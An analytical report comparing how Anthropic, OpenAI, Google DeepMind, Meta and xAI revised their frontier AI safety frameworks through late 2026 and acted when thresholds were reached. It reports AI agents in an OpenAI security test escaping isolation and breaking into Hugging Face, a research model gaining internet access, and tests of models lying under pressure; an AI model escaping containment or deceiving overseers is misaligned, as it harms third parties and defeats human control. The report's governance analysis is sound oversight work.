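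Mowshowitz objected that the new definition looks only at whether a model can replace scarce expertise and ignores other ways it could help. A state programme might already employ a leading specialist, for example. A model that halved the time the programme needed to build a weapon would have counted under the old wording if the weapon was bad enough, but it does not count under the new one. Anthropic reasons that the shortage of specialists is the main barrier to such weapons. If so, the new definition is closer to the real danger, but it leaves out groups that already have the specialists they need.

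Some smaller changes reduced scrutiny inside the company. Version 3.0 had required separate internal reviewers to comment on each report, but Anthropic now only has to ask for thorough internal feedback. It used to share the complete report with all staff who had regular security clearance. Since July, it has had to share the complete report with at least 200 employees, while the rest see a slightly shortened version. Anthropic says that a growing company needs to restrict its most sensitive information. Reports now have to cover an internal model if it could pose new risks through misalignment or automated research, but not if the only new risks involve weapons. However, Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public version, which it was already doing.

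Anthropic has also become more open about its amendments since 2024, when it left the wider competitor clause out of its changelog. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the policy changes since February in its introduction, with a separate entry for each of the two redefined thresholds.

### The Roadmap

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress and to try not to weaken goals only because it cannot meet them. It hopes public deadlines will push departments to cooperate, as it believes the ASL-3 requirements did. The table combines the current list, dated 19 October 2026, with the retired goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

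| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Plan a small research environment under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Postponed, then broadly met |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
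| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour follow its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find weaknesses in the weapons classifiers better than outside researchers do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Investigate cyberattacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
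| Keep central records of AI development and have AI monitor them | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make a wide range of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, and since expanded |

The strongest result concerns classifiers. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around them and compared it with the outside researchers it pays to do the same work. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It took one or two days, while the outside researchers had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence in meeting this goal.

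Ten days before its security research goal was due in May, Anthropic moved the deadline to the end of September to concentrate on broader security improvements, which it thought would do more good. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, though it had done little on physical security, and it planned to run some of its systems in isolated environments soon. For at least part of its systems, this weakens Anthropic's February argument that a single company cannot achieve very high security.

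Anthropic fell short of its goal of checking Claude against its "Constitution", the document describing how the company wants the model to behave. It had promised thorough attempts to find flaws in its own evidence that Claude is safe, but acknowledged that its attempts were less extensive than intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of the training data, because the checks had found nothing that its other reviews missed. Eighteen days after the deadline, it retired the whole goal while it considers which alignment goals would be most useful. Missing a Roadmap goal leads only to an entry in the log, whereas missing a safeguard under the old policy could have delayed a model.

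Anthropic thought AI might be able to automate top-level research as soon as early 2027, and expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. But it declared the research threshold met in November 2026. Its policy lists a monitored record of all critical AI development among the safeguards for that threshold. Three weeks before the declaration, the Roadmap still showed that record as unfinished, with a target of 1 January. An if-then commitment would have required the safeguard first, however early the models arrived.

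## How the other developers' frameworks changed

Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, Williams and Freund feared that others would use this as an excuse to weaken their own promises, especially about pausing, without becoming more open in return. They hoped other companies would copy Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmap instead. But some other developers had already loosened their frameworks.

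### OpenAI's first rewrite

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI governance documents, summarises the framework as limiting the release or development of models according to their risk. OpenAI rated each model before and after adding safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and would keep developing it only if every rating after safeguards was high or lower.

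In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this scheme with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has only two levels. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI sets severe harm at about the same scale as the catastrophes in Anthropic's policy, but counts grave injuries as well as deaths. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

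OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, but it has since called this method flawed. The criticism is fair, because a model that refuses a tester's questions would get a low risk rating even if a determined attacker could get past the refusals. But the old method gave a rating that OpenAI could compare with a fixed limit. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, now judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the framework sets no numerical threshold for that judgment.

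OpenAI's change log lists twelve changes. Some of those that loosened the framework are missing.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | In the change log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to test | At every doubling of effective compute, among other times | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it | No |
| What to test | Models that include versions fine-tuned for misuse | A version that rarely refuses, with fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights | Only as "more detail" on testing |
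| Outside checks | Independent audits of the ratings | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and it is feasible | No |
| Practice emergencies | At least once a year | Deprioritised | Yes |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Handled outside the framework | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Studied, without thresholds | Yes |
| Rivals' unsafe models | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Yes, as a clarification |

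OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and its harm must be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear weapons to a list of "Research Categories" partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information.

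Because the framework sets thresholds only for measurable dangers, a danger as severe as any other can have no threshold if nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI also moved long-range autonomy to the research list, saying that its account of the threat was not yet mature. It defined long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Fifteen months later, models in an internal OpenAI security test escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The framework still addressed this danger in part, since OpenAI had promised a separate report on safeguards against misaligned models if a High or Critical model was capable of long-range autonomy.

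### The halt at Critical

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a clearer commitment to pause than any version of Anthropic's. If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not define that standard, so the length of the halt depends partly on how quickly OpenAI can write one. OpenAI also judges whether its safeguards meet the standard.

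OpenAI might halt late under its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it keeps AI progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an advance as large as that from its o1 model to o3 in about four weeks. If OpenAI waited four months to confirm the speed-up, it would have made twenty months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to stop. It could act sooner by declaring that it has a superhuman researcher, but that takes more judgement. Anthropic's July 2026 threshold requires only a doubling of the pace of progress.

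OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but that did not happen. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On 18 August it said that it would revise the framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared Astra its first Critical model, described the safeguards such a model needed, and judged them good enough for release.

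OpenAI settled its standard for Critical hacking ability after it already had a model to apply the standard to. In 2023 Habryka and Greenblatt called Anthropic's undefined ASL-4 an IOU, and that description also fits OpenAI's Critical standard. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but outsiders could not check the safeguards against a standard written beforehand.

### What rivals can change

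OpenAI's competitor clause is narrower than the one Anthropic adopted in 2024, which let Anthropic act when a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival.

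The last condition prevents two companies from taking turns weakening their safeguards below each other's, but it sets no minimum. If the rival had no safeguards, a single weak filter would satisfy this condition. OpenAI would then be constrained mainly by the condition about overall risk, which it would assess itself.

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. This is part of every ordinary review, and OpenAI does not have to announce it. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without the company invoking the competitor clause.

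OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises the company's leadership, which appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without consulting it. Changes to the framework follow the same procedure, so the leadership can approve them unless the board intervenes. Anthropic, by contrast, needs its board's approval to amend its policy.

### OpenAI's changes from August to November 2026

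OpenAI designed the 2025 framework mainly around releases. For a model with High ability in biology, the framework required security controls during development, but it required safeguards against misuse only before outsiders could use the model. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. According to Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the concerns were still theoretical.

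Meanwhile, OpenAI announced new requirements in a series of posts. One of them, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), required monitoring of every reinforcement learning run and evaluation that involves tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. This rule is more definite than most in the framework because it names the models it covers, sets a time limit and takes extra computing to follow.

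The next step was less firm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about how much risk remains, as used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offered only initial guidelines while it worked on a framework to put them into rules. A developer that admits it can't yet make a rigorous safety case is being honest, but the admission doesn't commit it to wait until it can.

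OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), both the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

1. In research, the model works in isolation from the internet, because OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.
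2. Before staff can use the model outside that isolation, OpenAI tests how well it is aligned and how easily people can monitor it. The company also adds the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. At this stage the model can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code.
3. Before release, OpenAI runs more tests and publishes the results. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

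If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standard, the company may stop training or cancel a release. The review before staff use a model closes the largest gap in the 2025 framework, but OpenAI's own employees still carry it out. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions. A board committee oversees them.

Outsiders have gained some access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. It also set out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. In 2025, OpenAI had promised outside testing only when it saw a need.

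Whether these practices last depends partly on the teams that carry them out. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Google DeepMind: a promise that became a possibility

Google DeepMind's framework is built on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models every time their effective compute grew sixfold. If a model came close to a critical level before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause its release or development, or take other steps to keep it from crossing that level unprotected.

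Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its framework on 4 February 2025. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that it covered deceptive models that might one day trick people into giving up control of the technology. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* summarises it as requiring evaluations of how close a model is to a critical level. The new version was broader than the old one but committed the company to less. It replaced the sixfold interval with regular testing and made a hold one possible part of a response plan.

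In its revised framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that it might not adopt them unless other developers did too. Anthropic made a similar distinction between industry recommendations and its own commitments a year later, and attracted far more criticism for it. Google DeepMind had less to retract, since its first version was openly exploratory and nobody had treated it as a firm promise to pause.

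Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that the company added a critical level for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments.

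In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the critical levels helped to define how much risk the company would accept, a definition Campos had complained was missing from the first frameworks. But the critical levels for misalignment were "exploratory and intended for illustration only", and had no explicit criteria. The company therefore described how it might respond to a model that could undermine human control, without promising to treat any particular level of risk as unacceptable.

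Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated 17 April. The company added "tracked capability levels" alongside the critical capability levels in some areas. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks to RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Anthropic, by contrast, lowered its ASL-3 standard in May 2025 by excluding employees with access to the weights from the threats it covers.

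*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the new version, welcomes both changes but finds the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on Google DeepMind's own judgement. The company's firmest commitments are to procedures, such as testing models, assessing their risks and preparing plans, and a company can follow all of them and still decide that a dangerous model is acceptable. Google DeepMind says on its safety page that it will involve outsiders "where required or appropriate".

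### The Seoul deadline

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments were due to publish their frameworks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Nine published a finished framework in time: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42. xAI published only a draft by then and finished it in August.

The other six were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled after the deadline, lists twelve published frameworks, none of them from these six. Two of the twelve are from Magic and NVIDIA, which were not among the original sixteen companies. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in July 2026.

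The deadline clearly had some effect. Only four of the sixteen had published a framework before 2025, and six more did so in the weeks around the summit. Google DeepMind released its second version the week before, and OpenAI (2025) sent the summit a report on its progress. METR had hoped in 2023 that several developers would adopt frameworks, and a public deadline with governments watching helped bring that about. But a third of the signatories missed the deadline, and the pledge carried no penalty for missing it.

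The signatories had also pledged to stop if they could not keep a model's risks below their own thresholds. OpenAI's halt at Critical roughly matches that pledge, but Google DeepMind's possible hold does not.

### Meta and xAI

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework a week before the Paris summit. It covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and it starts from specific catastrophes that Meta wants to prevent. If a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one of them, and Meta cannot reduce that risk for the planned release, Meta rates the risk critical and stops development. If the model would help significantly but not be enough on its own, Meta rates the risk high and keeps the model within a small research team until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

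This is less strict than OpenAI's halt because Meta builds two exceptions into its definition of the critical level. A model reaches that level only after Meta concludes that safeguards can't solve the problem, so Meta doesn't have to stop as long as it believes its safeguards can work. The model must also "uniquely" enable the catastrophe, so another developer's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's below the threshold, even without a separate competitor clause. Even at the critical level, Meta promises to protect the model against theft only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

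xAI's draft of February 2025 applied only to future models that were not yet in development. The company promised a revised version within three months, but published it after six. In the August version, xAI did what few others had done and set numerical limits. To release a system, it wanted the model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. For loss of control, it wanted the model to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

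Anyone with the test results can check whether xAI has met these limits, which most frameworks don't allow. But the limits are weak. If a model had a 5 percent chance of answering each attempt at a restricted question, independently of the others, someone who tried twenty times would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but attackers can also choose better tricks than the test uses. A model that lies in 49 percent of cases on MASK would still meet the limit.

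The limits also applied to a model's behavior with its safeguards on, so a more dangerous model did not automatically require stronger safeguards. xAI allowed itself to release a model despite a bad result if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, for example if the model would help defenders more than attackers. It listed possible responses to an imminent catastrophe, including temporarily shutting the system down, but did not promise to stop development. This fell well short of the commitments it had signed in Seoul.

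### The frameworks side by side

The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 text and Google DeepMind's April 2026 text. For OpenAI, it combines the April 2025 framework with the autumn 2026 posts. For Meta and xAI, it uses the 2025 texts and takes the entries on outside review from Stelling and colleagues' 2025 study.

| Company | Pause language | Competitor clause | Outside review | Models used only inside the company |
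|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promises a delay in two narrow situations | Recommends stronger safeguards to the whole industry without committing to them alone | Compulsory if a report on a highly capable model is heavily redacted, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust demands it | Risk Reports cover those that could pose new risks through misalignment or automated research |
| OpenAI | Halts development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | May lower safeguards after a public announcement, but must stay more protective than the rival | When OpenAI thinks it necessary, plus a pilot with four organisations | Safety review before staff use, with monitoring |
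| Google DeepMind | A hold is a possible response since version 2.0 | Since version 2.0, has warned that adoption may depend on other developers | Where required or appropriate | Reviews of large internal deployments since version 3.0 |
| Meta | Stops development if it cannot reduce a critical risk | Built into the threshold, which a model must "uniquely" reach | No guarantee of free reporting | Only a small team may use a high-risk model |
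| xAI | May shut a system down in an emergency | No explicit clause, but expected benefits can justify a release | No guarantee of free reporting | Numerical limits apply to deployment |

Every company in the table has a way to continue when its safeguards fall short of its ideal. OpenAI has the firmest language on pausing, and Anthropic has the most definite rules on outside review.

### Did others follow Anthropic?

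Google DeepMind published its next revision less than two months after Anthropic's rewrite, and the main changes made its framework stricter. Its safeguards already depended partly on other developers, so the company had little reason to copy that part of Anthropic's policy.

OpenAI did not use the change as an excuse either, at least in what it has published. In May 2026 it issued a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond the law. From August, OpenAI added requirements for training and internal use. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has since gone further, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

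There is less evidence about Meta and xAI. The Future of Life Institute's grades for their frameworks moved slightly in opposite directions between December 2025 and July 2026.

The widespread loosening that Williams and Freund feared has not happened, but this is weaker evidence for the frameworks than it seems. OpenAI tightened its rules after its models broke into another company and its next model turned out to be unusually good at hacking. It would probably have done much of this whatever Anthropic had decided. Williams and Freund worried most about promises to pause, and OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical is the closest remaining equivalent of the one Anthropic dropped. Astra has now made that promise harder to keep, and OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework that contains it while still holding back parts of Astra's development. The best test of Williams and Freund's fear will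 be whether the promise survives that rewrite.

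## What companies did when risks or thresholds were reached

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each had to decide what to do with a model that had reached, or might have reached, one of their thresholds. They had also held models back when no threshold applied. In each case, it matters whether the company had written a trigger beforehand, whether the trigger fired, whether the company then did what its framework required, and whether it would have done the same without a framework, though the last is always partly guesswork.

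### Claude Opus 4

The clearest case of a threshold leading to action came in May 2025, when Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic had not confirmed that the model had reached the biological weapons threshold, but acted because its tests could not rule it out. It had its classifiers running when it released the model. It also declared that it met the ASL-3 security standard, which it had narrowed eight days earlier.

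Anthropic has given two accounts of why it built the classifiers. In February 2026 it said it had developed them "in order to comply with" its own ASL-3 standard. In October, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei gave the danger itself as the reason. He wrote that Anthropic had seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help people with biology, and had blocked what may have been real attempts to use them for weapons. Both accounts can be true, but the policy explains less of the decision if the danger was a large part of the reason. Some other companies have since added similar classifiers, so Anthropic would probably have built them eventually without the policy. The policy's most likely effect was on timing, because staff started work after the previous model to be ready for a threshold they expected to reach.

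Anthropic also wrote that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". So the case shows that Anthropic would keep a promise when the burden was moderate, which is much easier than keeping one that takes months of work.

### OpenAI's first High models

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later, in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, the level at which its framework requires safeguards before release. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system cards, its public reports on each model's tests and safeguards, that it was acting as a precaution, without definitive evidence that either model had reached that level.

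OpenAI also treated its threshold as reached without being certain that it was, and it added safeguards before both releases. Neither decision is known to have delayed a launch. It is hard to tell how much the framework contributed, because OpenAI judges for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient, and a company selling a tool that is good at hacking would want some protection against misuse anyway. The High label may have mattered more for later models, because OpenAI would have had to explain publicly why a more capable model needed less protection than one already labeled High.

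### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which had replaced the old pause commitment in February, had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company could have released the model generally without breaking its policy.

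The danger seems to have been real. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although the practical gain in finding them was less clear. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. If rivals kept to the trend, the delay used up more than half of Anthropic's lead. In June, about two months after announcing the restriction, the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Amodei's four months therefore presumably include time before the announcement.

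Supporters of the frameworks could reply that Anthropic had the testers and launch procedures for such a decision because it had spent years following a policy. That is plausible, though no one outside the company can check it. But a developer that restricts a model when no rule requires it remains free to release the next one. The decision fits Mowshowitz's view that version 3 would lead Anthropic to do roughly what it already believed was right.

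### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has promised more firmly than any other large developer to stop work on a sufficiently dangerous model. In July 2026, agents from one of its internal security tests broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused some of its work twice later that year. California later sued OpenAI over the break-in.

On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. This may have been the halt in development promised in its framework, since OpenAI had said on 7 August that Astra might be Critical in hacking. But the pause does not fit that promise well. If the 7 August statement required a halt, the halt was incomplete, because OpenAI held back only parts of Astra's development. If a halt was required only once OpenAI formally declared Astra Critical, about two weeks into the pause, the company no longer had a reason to halt,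 because it presented its safeguards at the same time.

The second pause had even less to do with thresholds. OpenAI disclosed in its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework measure what a model can do, not whether the company has contained it. The closest written rule is in OpenAI's newer monitoring requirements, which set a 30-minute limit for explaining security alarms.

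Incidents therefore explain the pauses better than the framework does. A company whose agents have just attacked another firm has good reason to pause and investigate even without a policy. In early September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". If-then commitments were supposed to provide that by making a company stop before anything had gone wrong.

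The break-in also changed minds at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry had to slow down for two reasons, the break-in and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thought every leading developer should act as if the break-in had happened to it, since milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. He also thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that current models had made extra time valuable.

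The only step Anthropic took on alone in September was to give outside evaluators such as METR roughly the same access as employees. Amodei wanted governments and the rest of the industry to join in setting any limit on the pace of progress.

### Anthropic's AI research threshold

In November Anthropic declared that it had met the AI research threshold in its policy, in a document meant for investors. It was about to sell shares to the public, and American law requires a company to describe its risks in a registration statement called an S-1. Anthropic changed one passage of that statement twice in fifteen days, as Zinner found by comparing the versions:

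- On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred".
- On 2 November, in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it added that it had already missed one such acceleration until afterwards. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

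The day before that last filing, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. This is consistent with the filing because the policy covers a doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic either expects or has observed, provided that automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of it and that progress would probably keep accelerating.

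The speed-up that Anthropic had already measured was close to the threshold. Its August Risk Report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which saw the unredacted text, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. At that level, a small change in what is measured would determine whether the threshold had been crossed. METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

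Anthropic deserves some credit for acting on a forecast. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is done, so a company that waits for them will declare the threshold late. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR lists Anthropic's predictions for future models among the material it could not share, because the company had redacted them to avoid helping other developers.

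The finding obliged Anthropic to do very little new. The company was already working on the measures it had planned for this threshold, though it had not finished its monitored record of AI development. It had only recommended the stronger measures to the industry. Its promise to delay if it had a clear lead was also unlikely to apply, since Amodei wrote later that month that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

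Version 2.2 would have required a much stronger response to the same finding. Its highest AI research threshold, a similar doubling of the pace, required at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic never finished defining ASL-4, so it would have had to finish the standard and meet it, stop training, or invoke the policy's competitor clause.

The declaration attracted little notice at first. Two days later Zinner could find no announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published on 18 November, still quoted the superseded phrase "may imminently meet".

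Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build more capable successors. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of warning the public that this could end in human extinction while boasting to investors that it was the company's "competitive advantage". The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called on Anthropic to stop the work immediately and push for a law requiring its competitors to stop too. Both had signed a wider statement against the company, organised by the Center for AI Safety. It had more than 1,000 signatories, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

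The institute's charge that Anthropic had removed "key tripwires" for self-improvement is largely fair, though the institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023 and writes like a campaigner. In February the company dropped the threshold for models that could do an entry-level researcher's job, and in July it made the remaining one harder to reach. The charge about investors also has some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that recursive self-improvement was Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic therefore has more reason to interpret this threshold generously than it does with most others, which concern abilities a developer would be happy never to see, such as help with biological weapons.

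### The training delay and the waiting period

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic had decided that it could not yet provide the security and alignment that the next generation needed. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

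The six-week pause applies to training, as Amodei's own words show in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Some of the press described it as a delayed release, including Johnson and the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring.

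Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model because it judged its own security inadequate for that model. This is close to what the abandoned pause commitment would have required. However, no published rule required the delay, and Anthropic had only recently set itself the standard it was trying to reach.

This also complicates Habryka's 2023 prediction that security requirements would never stop Anthropic for a month. He is still right on the terms he set, but he assumed that Anthropic could simply pay for whatever security it needed, and in November 2026 the work evidently also needed time.

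Amodei did not attribute the delay to the threshold finding, and he wrote that no safety or security incident had caused it. He probably remembered both the finding and the break-in at Hugging Face, which he had cited in September as a reason to slow down, but no rule connected either to the delay.

One LessWrong commenter asked whether the delay might be safety-washing, since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one generation of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Outsiders cannot rule out a more innocent version of the first commenter's account, in which the delay was real but required little sacrifice because the company had other uses for its computers.

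Amodei reported other changes that are harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle. According to Nolan, Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build and run its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These figures are Amodei's, but employees would know if they were false.

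Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading companies are so close together, and a developer with a three-month lead would give up half of it. The effect on when dangerous abilities arrive may be much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and got a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thought this slightly too low. The estimate does not measure the security improvements, which were the main purpose of the delay.

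Anthropic also announced that whenever it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland expects this rule to have more effect than the training delay, because the wait recurs with every new model.

| Waiting period, if kept up as AI takes over its own development | Median delay until AI fully automates AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
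|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are uncertain, and Lifland would prefer a period longer than 90 days. The Straits Times interpreted the gap between what Amodei recommends and what his company is doing as a sign of commercial pressure. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

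The waiting period has a set length and starts at a specified event, so it is closer to an if-then commitment than anything else Anthropic did that month. But Anthropic calls it an experiment and decides which models advance the frontier. Both measures still went further than Mowshowitz expected in October, when he took the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down alone.

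### What the choices cost

In October Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, argued in public about how much Anthropic had given up for safety. Calvin had listed nine things from the previous year that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei answered with a list of choices that he said had been good for safety and very costly to the business.

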